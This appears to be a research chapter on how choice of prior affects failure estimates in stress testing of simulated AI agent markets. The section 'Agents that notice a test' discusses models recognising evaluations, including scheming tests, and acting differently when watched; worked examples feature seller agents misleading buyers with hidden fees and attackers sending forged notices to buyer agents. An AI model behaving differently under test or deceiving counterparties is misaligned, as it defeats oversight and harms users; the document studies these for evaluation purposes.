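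*Agentic Interactions* showed that differences in instructions matter as well as differences in models. A tester who lets one model invent the instructions for every seller will probably get less variety than real sellers produce. It would be better to collect instructions from a sample of real sellers and give them to the simulated agents.

Simulated populations may also lack common causes that affect real users. After a news report about stolen bicycles, thousands of users might ask their agents for proof of ownership on the same day. A random sample of separate conversations gives the right average rate for such requests but does not show that they arrive together. To capture this clustering, the tester has to sample whole days or weeks of activity from the logs.

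Checks on individual users would not reveal most of these errors. A tester can look for them by comparing the simulated market with the real one on quantities that depend on many participants, such as the spread of prices for similar bicycles or the largest number of failed purchases in an hour. Agreement among several simulators is useful but can't replace this comparison because, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues point out, it is not evidence about real people. If no such market exists yet, the comparison is impossible, and the simulation's likelihoods depend on assumptions about how participants influence one another.

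## Disturbances chosen by an opponent or altered by the test

Someone who wants the buyer's agent to overspend will look for a message that works, and records of ordinary use may contain nothing like it. One argument holds that deliberate acts of this kind have no usable prior:

1. An opponent picks the act that works best.
2. Which act works best depends on the defences.
3. So no distribution that a tester fixes before the defences are known can describe what the opponent will do.

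If this is right, adaptive stress testing can't rank a forged payment notice against a clumsy request, because only the clumsy request has a probability.

### Many attackers reuse what already works

Evidence from computer crime counts against the first step. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) reports that attacks on the web use about 100 of the 50,000 security flaws listed in public databases. They argue that writing a program to exploit a new flaw takes a lot of skilled work, while reusing an existing program takes little, so attackers keep an exploit until too few vulnerable targets remain. An earlier study of more than a million computers, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), found that a single flaw accounted for most attacks on a given software version, and that attackers replaced an exploit after about two years.

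A distribution can describe habits this stable, but the findings concern mass attackers, who go after large numbers of ordinary computers. Allodi and colleagues distinguish them from the few skilled groups that study one valuable target and tailor an attack to it. The first step fits those groups much better. The data also predate language models that can write exploits. In the bicycle market, a forged notice is only text, so an opponent can try new versions with almost no effort.

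Assuming the worst can also do harm. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) used reinforcement learning to train defenders of a simulated computer network, and those trained against a worst-case attacker learned poorer strategies.

If an opponent always picks the best act, a tester who knew the opponent's options and payoffs could predict the choice exactly, but the tester usually doesn't know them.

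### Opponents react to the defences they notice

The second step has better support. *Game Theory on the Ground* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2020) studied rangers' records from two national parks in Uganda, which it divided into one-kilometre squares. It estimated how earlier patrols affected the chance of finding snares or other signs of poaching, adjusting for each square's attractiveness to poachers and the distance rangers were currently walking there.

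More patrolling in one period went with less poaching in the next. In the yearly data, an increase of one standard deviation in patrolling cut the odds of finding poaching by about 26 per cent. The same increase in earlier finds of poaching, which usually meant that rangers had removed snares, cut the odds by about 40 per cent. Xu and colleagues suggest that poachers notice missing snares more than patrols, since poachers and rangers seldom meet. In one park, only 111 of 2,063 observations of poaching were direct sightings of poachers. Opponents may therefore not change what they try in response to a defence they never notice.

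Xu and colleagues also conclude that poachers move to neighbouring squares. The evidence for this is weaker, because it is a link between poaching in a square and earlier finds in the squares around it. A wave of poaching that spread across an area would produce the same link.

### Priors that depend on the defences

The third step is true only of a distribution that ignores the defences. The disturbance model $p(x \mid s)$ can account for them, because the state $s$ can include them. In adaptive stress testing, the main defences belong to the system under test, so the tester knows them before the search begins. The tester then needs a separate distribution for each set of defences.

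Such a model can make useful predictions. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) describes one that uses patrol records to predict how likely rangers are to find poaching in each square at a given level of patrolling. In a Cambodian field test, rangers who did not know which squares the model had rated as risky found poaching in 14 of 42 high-risk squares and none of 36 low-risk ones, after walking similar distances per square. An earlier trial in Uganda was less convincing because, although rangers found poaching in a larger share of the high-risk squares, they also walked further in them, and their finds per kilometre were no higher. All these trials took place where patrols had been rare, so they are weak evidence of how well the model predicts poachers' reactions to a new defence.

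### The dispute over terrorism risk

Analysts of terrorism have argued about the same problem for years. The US Department of Homeland Security has promoted the formula

$$\text{Risk} = P(\text{attack}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attack}) \times \text{consequences}.$$

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended this approach, arguing that every probability is conditional on what the analyst knows, whether it concerns terrorism, a natural hazard or an engineered system. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, objected that an attack depends on what the attacker knows, and the attacker may know more than the analyst.

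They give the example of an attacker with two plans. Plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B has 60 per cent. An attacker who can learn nothing more will choose B. If the attacker can find out whether B would work, the chance that they choose B is 60 per cent and the chance that they choose A is 40 per cent. If the attacker can investigate both plans and prefers A when both would work, the chances are 30 per cent for A, 42 per cent for B and 28 per cent for no attack. The defender's estimates of each plan's chance of success are the same in all three cases.

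The difference affects what the defender should do. When the attacker can investigate only B, splitting the budget saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for protecting only against B.

Past frequencies can mislead too. In another invented example, attacks of type A succeeded 46 per cent of the time and attacks of type B 11 per cent, so A looks like the greater danger. But skilled attackers carried out most of the A attacks and very few of the B attacks. Skilled attackers succeeded 50 per cent of the time with A and 91 per cent with B, while the others succeeded 10 per cent of the time with A and 5 per cent with B. Stronger defences against A would push both groups towards B, the method that works better for skilled attackers. Market logs could hide the same pattern if experienced sellers preferred one trick and beginners another.

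Ezell replied that this criticism only "repackaged" limitations his team had already identified. Brown and Cox (2011) reject that charge in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*. In the same exchange, Brown and Cox (2011) argue that when attackers know more than analysts, the probabilities of the attackers' actions may not be defined given the analysts' information. That seems too strong, because an analyst who doesn't know what the attacker has learned can still assign probabilities to the possibilities, although they may be poor.

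Brown and Cox accept that a defender can model what an attacker might learn, but they object to skipping this work and assigning a probability directly to the attack. The National Academies' *The Path Forward* advised the department to treat risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequences, not necessarily their product, and to recognise how complex each of these is for terrorism. The analyst still needs a way to calculate the probability of attack.

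### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis is one such method. As Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, explain, the analyst solves the opponent's decision problem and assigns probabilities to whatever she doesn't know about the opponent's goals, knowledge and capabilities. If the opponent sees defence $d$ before choosing act $a$, then

$$p(a \mid d) = P\big(a \text{ maximises } \Psi(d, a')\big) ,$$

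where $a'$ runs over the acts available and $\Psi$ is the opponent's expected payoff. $\Psi$ is random because the analyst is unsure of the opponent's aims and beliefs. A computer draws one possible set of aims and beliefs, finds the best act for it, and repeats this many times. The share of draws in which an act comes out best is its probability.

The following calculation applies this to a seller's agent, with invented figures. An honest offer earns the seller $20 on average. The agent can instead advertise a low price and add a fee at the end. This earns $50 if the buyer's agent pays, but loses $10 if the buyer's agent notices. It notices 10 per cent of the time without a check on the final bill, and 80 per cent of the time with one. The expected payoff of the misleading offer is therefore

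$$0.9 \times 50 - 0.1 \times 10 = 44 \;\text{ without the check}, \qquad 0.2 \times 50 - 0.8 \times 10 = 2 \;\text{ with it.}$$

A seller's agent that always took the higher payoff would mislead every buyer without a check and none with one. A noisy best-response rule allows for mistakes by making better acts more probable but not certain:

$$P(\text{mislead}) = \frac{e^{\lambda u_m}}{e^{\lambda u_m} + e^{\lambda u_h}} .$$

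Here $u_m$ and $u_h$ are the dollar payoffs of the misleading and honest offers. *Steganography and Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2024) explains that the choice is random when $\lambda$ is zero, and that the rule approaches a perfect best response as $\lambda$ grows without limit.

| $\lambda$ (per dollar) | Probability of misleading offer without check | With check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
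| 0.05 | 77% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 3% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% |

At $\lambda = 0.1$, 14 per cent of offers are misleading and the check misses a fifth of them, so a misleading offer gets past the check in 2.8 per cent of negotiations. A tester who added the check but kept the old figure of 92 per cent would predict 18 per cent, more than six times the correct rate.

The probability can also come from the tester's own uncertainty, as in the formula of Banks and colleagues. Suppose the seller's agent always picks the best act, but the tester doesn't know how much a successful trick earns. The tester gives this gain a lognormal distribution with a median of $50 and a standard deviation of 0.7 on the log scale. The agent does best by misleading the buyer if the gain exceeds $23 without the check or $140 with it, so the probability that it misleads the buyer is 86 per cent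 without the check and 7 per cent with it.

The check works partly because the seller's agent knows about it. If the agent thought there was only a 10 per cent chance of a check, it would still mislead 88 per cent of buyers at $\lambda = 0.1$. The agent might also switch to misdescribing the bicycle's condition. If the expected gain from that trick were $15 with or without the check on the bill, introducing the check would raise the trick's probability from 5 to 34 per cent.

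The weak point is $\lambda$, because with the check in place, the probability of a misleading offer falls from 29 to 3 per cent as $\lambda$ rises from 0.05 to 0.2. A tester would have to estimate $\lambda$ from sellers' agents that faced known checks, and the rule itself may be too simple. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2015) fitted a noisy-response model to data that included 655 poaching attacks, but a more flexible model better predicted the number of attacks in each place.

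The tester may not know how the opponent decides, either. Banks and colleagues suggest mixing several types, for example one third who act without strategy, one third who respond to such people, and one third who seek an equilibrium. In *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026), a simulated traveller gained an advantage from this kind of analysis, with a prior over the types of opponent she might face. When there are many opponents, Banks and colleagues suggest treating their actions as conditionally independent to save computation. That would be risky in a market where many sellers' agents run on the same model, unless the actions are conditioned on the model's version.

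### Malice, self-interest and drift

Malicious users try to cause the failure. They can often rent the buyer's agent and practise on it in private, the kind of research Brown and Cox describe, so the message they finally send is one they have already seen succeed. For these users, the probability that a person would write a given sentence matters much less than the probability that an attacker would find one that works. The tester also needs to know how many users are malicious and how much effort they will make.

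A seller's agent that adds a late fee may be pursuing its owner's profit without any malicious purpose. The payoff calculation suits this case best, because the payoffs are mostly in money and the market has records of sales and fees. But a language model's behavior also depends on its training and its owner's instructions, so it may not choose the action with the highest payoff. The tester can find out whether it does by running the seller's agent against buyers with and without the check.

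Behaviour can also drift without anyone intending it. Sellers' agents may copy the wording of listings that sold well, buyers' agents may learn to distrust that wording, and sellers' agents may then change it again. Each change alters the payoffs for everyone else, so a payoff table soon goes out of date. Banks and colleagues describe a simpler forecast based on how often the other side has chosen each act, but this forecast is slow to reflect changes. If 5 per cent of the first 1,000 offers are misleading and then half of the next 100 are, the overall rate is still only 9 per cent.

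Using only recent records helps, but leaves fewer of them. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* trained its model on three years of records, although some parks had up to 18, because older records were less useful for predicting the future. A tester can also let the agents adapt inside the simulation. The simulation then produces the drift, and the tester needs a prior over how the agents learn.

### Agents that notice a test

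Records of an agent's behaviour are a biased sample if it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 can recognise tests. They gave complete records of its work to a separate copy of the model, which had to classify each as real use or a test. They also used a monitor to search GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

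| Source of the records | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100.00% | 1.20% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100.00% | 0% |
| AIME, a mathematics contest | 99.93% | 0% |

Two further ability tests, both private, had classification rates of 98.9 and 99.5 per cent. Simulated deployment, which continues real conversations, was almost indistinguishable from real use.

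The classification rates show that GPT-5.2 can recognise traditional tests when asked, but not how often it does so unprompted while working. The classifier relied mostly on obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in about a quarter of the scheming tests and much less often elsewhere, though it may have recognised more tests than it mentioned. Neither set of figures shows that it changed its behaviour. A model can recognise a mathematics contest and still solve the problems exactly as it would for a user.

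Williams and colleagues have some evidence that awareness of a test affects a model's behaviour. Monitors read the model's reasoning and actions and rated how far awareness of an alignment test had influenced its decisions, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 1.14 in the scheming tests and 0.0006 in real use. But monitors can misjudge what caused a decision when they rely on the model's reasoning. A controlled experiment would give the model the same task with and without the signs of a test and compare its behaviour.

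This bias could be large. Imagine a seller's agent that misleads 20 per cent of buyers when it believes the market is real and 2 per cent when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests, the recorded rate will be 2.2 per cent. If it mistakes 5.4 per cent of real negotiations for tests, the rate in real use will be 19 per cent, almost nine times as high. Collecting more test records would not reduce this error. Tests could also overstate the rate, because an agent that thinks nothing is real might take risks it would otherwise avoid.

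A search for failures may make agents more likely to suspect a test, because it steers the simulation towards unusual events. The likelihood term in the reward reduces this effect somewhat by favouring ordinary disturbances. A tester can check for the effect by using a classifier to tell simulated market records, including those of paths that ended in failure, from real ones. If the classifier labels the failure paths as simulated far more often than ordinary simulated paths, the agents' behaviour on the failure paths is doubtful evidence of what they would do in use.

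### What changes after a failure is published

Publishing an estimate of how likely a failure is can change that likelihood. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who sees the ranking avoids the top two, expecting strong defences, and the bottom two, expecting them to fail. The attacker therefore chooses the middle one, which makes the ranking wrong. Another attacker, unsure what will work, tries whatever the defender's analysis rates most likely to succeed, so a random ranking would be as accurate as an expert one.

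These are thought experiments, and the effect may be small in practice. Allodi and colleagues cite research in which untimely disclosure of software flaws did not seem to increase the volume of attacks. But an attacker usually has to turn a software flaw into a working exploit, whereas anyone can copy a published message to a buyer's agent.

Fixes reduce failures, but some take effect much faster than others. Allodi and colleagues cite evidence that fixing 90 per cent of vulnerable systems can take more than six months. If a forged payment notice became fifty times as common after publication, and fixes removed 90 per cent of the remaining vulnerable agents every six months, the rate of overspending would take about ten months to return to its old level. A company that runs the agent centrally could fix every copy within days, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic update.

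A published likelihood therefore needs a date and the agent version it applies to. After a fix, the tester has to revise the prior before searching again, because opponents may switch to a trick that few of them tried while the forged notice still worked.

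## How a change of prior changes the failures reported

A revised prior can put a different failure at the top of the list even if nobody has changed the agent under test. Suppose the buyer's agent in the bicycle market can overspend in three ways:

- F1 needs a faulty update to the model behind the agent. Such an update is in force during a given purchase with probability $u$.
- F2 needs two ambiguous requests from the user in the same purchase. Each request is ambiguous with probability $q$, independently of the other, so F2 has probability $q^2$.
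- F3 needs one misleading offer from a seller's agent, which has probability $a$.

Three testers run the same simulator with different priors. The first estimates the probabilities from the market's logs. The second asks experts, who worry more about updates. The third wants to prepare for attackers and sets the probability of a misleading offer at 5 per cent. All the figures are invented.

| Prior | $q$ | F1 ($u$) | F2 ($q^2$) | F3 ($a$) | Most likely failure | Probability of any failure |
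|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 | F2 | 0.40% |
| Expert judgement | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | F1 | 1.24% |
| Stress on attackers | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.05 | F3 | 5.13% |

Each tester would recommend a different repair. The repair for F1 is to run tests after every update, for F2 to have the agent ask its user to clarify a request, and for F3 to check sellers' offers.

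### When the order switches

F2 ranks above F1 when $q^2 > u$ and above F3 when $q^2 > a$. F1 ranks above F3 when $u > a$. F2 therefore comes first only if

$$q > \sqrt{\max(u, a)} .$$

With the values of $u$ and $a$ from the logs, the threshold for $q$ is 0.032. F2 loses first place if $q$ falls from 0.05 to below this threshold, which is a drop by a factor of 1.6. For the same change in ranking, $u$ would have to rise by a factor of 2.5, or $a$ by a factor of 5. The result is most sensitive to $q$ because F2 needs two ambiguous requests, so its likelihood depends on $q^2$. If a failure needs six such requests and the tester overestimates $q$ by a factor of 1.6, the estimated likelihood of the path will be 17 times too high.

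Errors of this size are realistic. OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true $q$ were lower than the estimate from the logs by that factor, F2 would still lead narrowly, at 0.0011 against 0.001. If the value used for $u$ were also too low by the same factor, F1 would lead.

The assumption of independence can matter more than any of the three numbers. Some users habitually write ambiguous requests. Suppose a user who has written one ambiguous request has a 60 per cent chance of writing another. Under the experts' prior, the probability of F2 then rises from 0.0004 to $0.02 \times 0.6 = 0.012$, and F2 moves from last place to first.

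### Reordered, rescaled, excluded or missed

In the table, changing the prior changes both the order of the failures and the total probability of failure. Either change can happen without the other. If all three failures become three times as likely, the total roughly triples but the order stays the same. If F1 and F2 exchange probabilities under the logs' prior, F1 moves to first place but the total stays at 0.40 per cent. The order matters most to a developer deciding what to repair first, and the total matters most to a company deciding whether to release the agent.

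A prior can also exclude a failure by leaving its cause out of the support. Suppose a provider has released five updates in a year, none of them faulty. If the tester uses raw counts, $u$ is zero and the search can never return F1. If the tester adds 1 to the counts of faulty and sound updates, the next update has a one in seven chance of being faulty. With an update every 73 days, and faulty ones in force for about five days, as in OpenAI's sycophancy episode,

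$$u = \tfrac{1}{7} \times \tfrac{5}{73} \approx 0.01 .$$

That is high enough to rank F1 first under the logs' values for $q$ and $a$. The records are the same in both cases, so whether F1 is absent or ranks first depends on how the tester treats a zero.

A search can also miss a failure that the prior allows. Many simulators draw disturbances from the prior, so a limited number of runs mostly covers what the prior makes common. In 1,000 random purchases under the logs' prior, there is a 61 per cent chance that F3 never occurs. Under the prior that emphasises attackers, F3 would occur about 50 times, but there is a 67 per cent chance that F2 would never occur. More runs would eventually find such a failure, but not one outside the prior's support. Search settings can also change the results under a single prior, as in the truck study, so a fair comparison of two priors needs the same search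 method and number of runs.

### Swapping the source of prompts

The most direct evidence from language models comes from RARETRAP, a method that Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use to estimate how often a model gives an extreme response. They needed an explicit probability distribution over prompts, and they built one from a surrogate, a second language model whose only role is to supply the prompts. Every language model represents each token as a point in a space with many dimensions, called the token's embedding. RARETRAP turns the surrogate's embeddings into prompts in four steps:

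1. It draws a list $z$ of 200 numbers from a standard normal distribution.
2. For each of the prompt's 40 positions, it converts $z$ into a point in the embedding space.
3. It fills each position with the token whose embedding is closest to that point.
4. It converts the 40 tokens into text and sends the text to the model under test.

The point for position $\ell$ is

$$e_\ell(z) = \mu + C^{1/2} Q R_\ell\, z .$$

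$\mu$ is the average of the surrogate's embeddings and $C$ is their covariance matrix, which describes how they spread out. The matrix $Q$ places the 200 numbers in the larger space, and $R_\ell$ rotates them differently for each position. RARETRAP chooses $Q$ and $R_\ell$ at random once and then keeps them fixed. A prompt's probability is the probability that $z$ lands in the region that produces it.

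This gives every prompt a well-defined probability, but the prompts are short strings of characters from several scripts, with no clear request, and don't resemble anything a user would normally write. Eshra and colleagues looked for excessive length, meaning a response of at least 20,000 tokens, and extreme repetition, which they measured by how few of the two-, three- and four-token sequences in a response were distinct.

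If at least 20 of the first 200 prompts cause the behaviour, RARETRAP reports their share directly. Otherwise it extends the sample to 1,000, keeps the 100 prompts with the most extreme responses, and makes small random changes to their $z$ to find 900 more whose responses meet a threshold set by those 100. It repeats this until enough responses show the behaviour. Each round contributes a factor of 0.1, so if 30 per cent of the sample causes the behaviour after two rounds, the estimate is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.003$. In all four cases that Eshra and colleagues tested, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95 per cent interval from plain random sampling.

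They then changed the surrogate and kept the tested model the same. For eight models with downloadable weights, they compared prompts from the model's own embeddings with prompts from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. For two newer models, they compared two small surrogates.

| Model under test | Behaviour | First surrogate | Second surrogate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | Length | Itself: 0.545 | Qwen3-0.6B: 0.0093 | 59 times lower |
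| Mistral-7B | Length | Itself: 0.019 | Qwen3-0.6B: 0.090 | 4.7 times higher |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Repetition | Qwen3-0.6B: 0.050 | Qwen2.5-0.5B: 0.00088 | 56 times lower |

Eshra and colleagues describe the changes as reaching two orders of magnitude, although the largest ratio in their results is 59. Neither surrogate always gave the higher estimate. For length, switching to Qwen3-0.6B lowered the estimate for four of the eight models and raised it for three. The remaining model, Phi-4-reasoning, exceeded 20,000 tokens on every prompt with both surrogates. The largest changes are too big to be due to chance, because an estimate of 0.545 from 200 prompts has a standard error of only about 0.035.

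The swap also changed which behaviour was more likely in a single model, as in the example with three failures. With prompts from Qwen3-0.6B, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning was 44 times as likely to repeat itself as to write an excessively long response. With prompts from Qwen2.5-0.5B, the two were almost equally likely, at 0.0061 and 0.0067. For Qwen3.8-27B, an excessively long response was 1.5 times as likely as repetition with prompts from Qwen3-0.6B and 98 times as likely with prompts from Qwen2.5-0.5B.

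A related surrogate doesn't guarantee similar results. Qwen3-14B shares a vocabulary with Qwen3-0.6B, and its two estimates for length were close (0.0033 and 0.0039), but its two estimates for repetition differed by a factor of 15.

Even with the same surrogate, the results depend heavily on how RARETRAP converts numbers into prompts. Eshra and colleagues tried a simpler conversion that ignores the spread of the embeddings, using the same 100 draws of $z$ for both versions. The median response length fell from over 20,000 tokens to 592 for Nemotron-Nano-9B and rose from 70 to 125 for OLMo-3-7B. In another test, doubling the number of positions from 40 to 80 raised the estimate of repetition in Qwen3-14B from 0.00041 to 0.012, although chance in single runs may account for part of that increase. A tester would therefore have to fix the surrogate, the conversion and the number of positions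 before comparing models.

The support depends on the same choices. If no value of $z$ leads to a point where a token is the nearest one, that token has zero probability in every position. Drawing $z$ from a wider normal distribution would change the probabilities of prompts, but such a token would still have zero probability.

Eshra and colleagues call their distributions reference measures and warn against reading the results as rates in real use. Each distribution is fixed by convention so that models face the same prompts, which makes it useful for comparison. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the probability of excessive length ranged from 0.0013 to 1 across ten models, so some models cope much better than others with these strange prompts.

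The gap was smaller between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the same surrogate, their estimates were 0.013 and 0.00034, a ratio of 39. Eshra and colleagues tested these two models with only one surrogate. Switching surrogates changed other estimates by more than a factor of 39, so the order of these two might not hold for other prompts.

### Errors in the operational profile

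Software engineers have worked on the same problem for decades. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) defines an operational profile as a quantitative description of how people will use a system. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) calculates the probability of failure on the next task by summing the profile's probabilities for all tasks on which the system fails, just as $P_{\text{fail}}$ sums the probabilities of failure paths. Two people who use the same program for different tasks can therefore face different failure rates.

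This sum is also why the number of faults a search finds is a poor measure of reliability. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. But these intervals depend on the operational profile. If users begin to write the triggering input a thousand times as often, one of these rare faults will cause a failure about every five years.

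Studies disagree about how much an error in the profile matters. Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996) applied several statistical models of reliability to a program with known faults and found that errors in the profile didn't heavily affect the predictions. The effect depended on how accurately engineers had tested the program. In *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates*, Chen, Mathur and Rego used randomly generated program structures and found that errors in the estimates grew nonlinearly with errors in the profile. In *Reliability assessment of service-based software under operational profile uncertainty*, Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo assume that predictions from operational testing can't be trusted unless the profile is accurate.

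Part of the explanation may lie in how evenly the tests cover the program. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, starts from an upper limit on a program's failure rate after a given number of tests, if engineers fix every fault they find. When the profile changes, the limit changes by the factor

$$S = \sum_j \frac{L_j}{L} \cdot \frac{q'_j}{q_j} .$$

Here $q_j$ is how often segment $j$ of the program runs per test, $q'_j$ is how often it runs per use under the new profile, and $L_j/L$ is its share of the program's length. The formula assumes that every line is equally likely to contain a fault and that a faulty segment causes failures in proportion to how often it runs.

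Consider a program with three segments of equal length, one that always runs and two alternative branches. If the tests took one branch 99 per cent of the time but users take each branch half the time, the ratios of frequency in use to frequency in testing are 1, 0.505 and 50, and the limit rises by a factor of 17. If the tests had instead used both branches equally and users took one 99 per cent of the time, the ratios would be 1, 1.98 and 0.02, and the limit wouldn't change.

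Bishop found a similar contrast in a program that decides when to shut down a nuclear reactor. After tests that concentrated on central input values, the predicted limit on the failure rate rose by a factor of 115 for evenly spread inputs and 346 for mostly extreme ones. After tests with evenly spread inputs, the limit changed by a factor of between 0.90 and 1.21 for the other input profiles. He measured the effect of 12 known faults, and the failure rates after a change of profile stayed within the predicted limits. He still recommends realistic tests, with extra tests for rarely used program segments.

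A tester can't count in this way how often each part of a language model runs, so the formula doesn't apply directly. But the tester can count requests by category, and extra tests of rare categories should make the results less dependent on how common those categories turn out to be.

#### Categories with different failure rates

An error in the profile also matters more when categories of use have very different failure rates. If $p_k$ is the share of tasks in category $k$ and $\theta_k$ is the failure rate there, a new profile $p'$ changes the total by

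$$\Delta P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_k (p'_k - p_k)\,\theta_k .$$

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the task profile as an adjustable input and, for lack of real usage data, bases it on the sizes of benchmark datasets. Zhao reports that in this evaluation GPT-4o correctly answered 90.9 per cent of the questions on one reading test and 55.2 per cent on another. If nine tenths of a user's tasks were like the first test and the rest like the second, the failure rate would be 12.7 per cent. For a user with the opposite proportions, it would be 41.2 per cent. The chance of completing ten independent tasks without failure would be 26 per cent for the first user and 0.5 per cent for the second.

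The effect was much smaller in the closest study of several agents. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three language models read official web pages about chemicals and vote on which hazard warnings each page listed. They divided the chemicals into those with one warning and those with several, and assumed that 20 per cent of use would concern the first group. They estimated a probability of between 3.6 and 6.2 per cent that the vote would fail, a range of 2.6 percentage points. Letting that share vary from 5 to 35 per cent widened the range only to 3.8 points, so most of the uncertainty came from limited evidence about the agents.

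The share mattered little because the estimated failure rates of the two groups differed by only about four percentage points, so moving 15 per cent of use from one to the other changed the total by about 0.6 points. The failure rate of the voting software mattered more. Tunctürk and colleagues had assumed it was 0.1 per cent. Raising it to 5 per cent moved the whole range to between 8.3 and 10.8 per cent. The study covered only nine chemicals, two of them in the first group, so its figures are rough.

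In the bicycle market, a misleading offer of the kind in F3 always leads to overspending, and an ordinary offer never does. Because the categories differ as much as they can, a small error in the share of these misleading offers has the largest possible effect on the total.

### Changing the model behind the agents

A prior for an agent ecosystem also has to cover which models the agents run on. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, tested seven models in a small simulated social network. In each trial, 12 agents running on the same model wrote posts about a platform policy question, such as whether to label AI content, and voted on one another's posts over six rounds. Usman and Williamson compared agents that saw a feed of popular posts with agents that saw only the topic. They also compared one hostile account with four,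 keeping the number of hostile posts each agent saw the same.

| Outcome | Four core models | Three larger versions |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in similarity of wording with the feed | 0.0082 | 0.0109 |
| Change in agents still on a chosen side of the issue, with the feed | −3.9 points | −1.0 point (inconclusive) |
| Extra movement towards the hostile view with four accounts, on a scale from −3 to 3 | +0.057 (inconclusive) | −0.040 (inconclusive) |

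The first finding, that the feed makes the agents' wording more similar, held in six of the seven models, although the effect was small. The loss of opinions on one side was much less general, at 12.5 points for Qwen 3.5 4B and zero for Gemma 4 E4B. The estimated effects of the number of hostile accounts have opposite signs in the two groups of models, but both are compatible with no effect, so they don't show a reversal.

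The average loss of 3.9 points therefore depends on giving each of the four core models equal weight. Without Qwen 3.5 4B, the average loss would be about 1 point. If three quarters of the simulated networks ran on that model, the average loss would be about 9.6 points. A tester would report almost no loss of opinions in the first case and a serious loss in the second. These are averages over separate networks that each used one model, so they don't predict what would happen in a network that mixed models.

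No study found so far has varied the prior over a whole agent ecosystem, including its users, updates and competing agents, and compared the failures that a search then reports. The available evidence concerns single models and small groups of agents. The effect could be larger in a market, because many agents can fail from a common cause. In the earlier example of 20 agents that misbehave together, the probability of the joint failure was almost proportional to the probability of a faulty shared update. A tenfold error in the update's probability would therefore cause an about tenfold error in the estimated probability of every failure that depends on it.

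### Re-scoring stored failures

A tester who adopts a new prior doesn't always have to search again. If the simulator has stored the states and disturbances along each failure path, the tester can multiply the path's old likelihood by

$$\frac{p'(x)}{p(x)} = \prod_{t} \frac{p'(x_t \mid s_t)}{p(x_t \mid s_t)} ,$$

where $p$ is the old prior and $p'$ the new one. The path still ends in failure, provided the system under test responds to the same disturbances in the same way.

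The same ratio can correct the total probability of failure if the stored failures come from random sampling. Suppose the tester has simulated 100,000 purchases under the logs' prior. The table shows the expected number of failures of each kind, the ratio for each new prior, and the product of the two.

| Failure | Number stored | Ratio, expert prior | Weighted number | Ratio, attacker prior | Weighted number |
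|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 100 |
| F2 | 250 | 0.16 | 40 | 0.16 | 40 |
| F3 | 50 | 4 | 200 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Total | 400 | | 1,240 | | 5,140 |

Dividing the totals by 100,000 gives 1.24 and 5.14 per cent, almost exactly the figures from a direct calculation. The results differ slightly because the ratios in the table leave out the disturbances that didn't occur. Zhao recommends the same kind of correction, importance sampling, for tests designed to produce failures more often than they would occur in use.

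The corrected figures can be much less certain than the original ones. Under the attacker prior, nearly all of the total comes from 50 stored cases of F3, each with a weight of 100, so the 400 stored failures carry only about as much information as 53 equally weighted ones. With only 1,000 simulated purchases, the tester would probably have stored no case of F3. The corrected total would then average 0.14 per cent instead of 5.1 per cent, and the tester could not detect the mistake from the stored failures.

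Long paths make the problem worse because the ratios multiply. If each of 20 messages in a negotiation is 1.2 times as likely under the new prior, the whole path is 38 times as likely. A few long paths can then dominate the estimate.

Re-scoring by category also assumes that the mix of wordings within each category stays the same. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. If a new group of users writes ambiguous requests in a different style, correcting only the share of such requests could give the wrong failure rate.

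Adaptive stress testing steers towards failure, so its stored paths aren't a random sample from the prior. The ratio still ranks those paths correctly under the new prior, but it can't give the total probability of failure unless the tester also knows how likely the search was to try each path. A search that keeps only its best result would store F2 under the logs' prior, and a tester who later adopted the experts' prior couldn't discover that F1 now ranked higher. Storing every failure the search finds adds little overhead and makes later corrections more useful.

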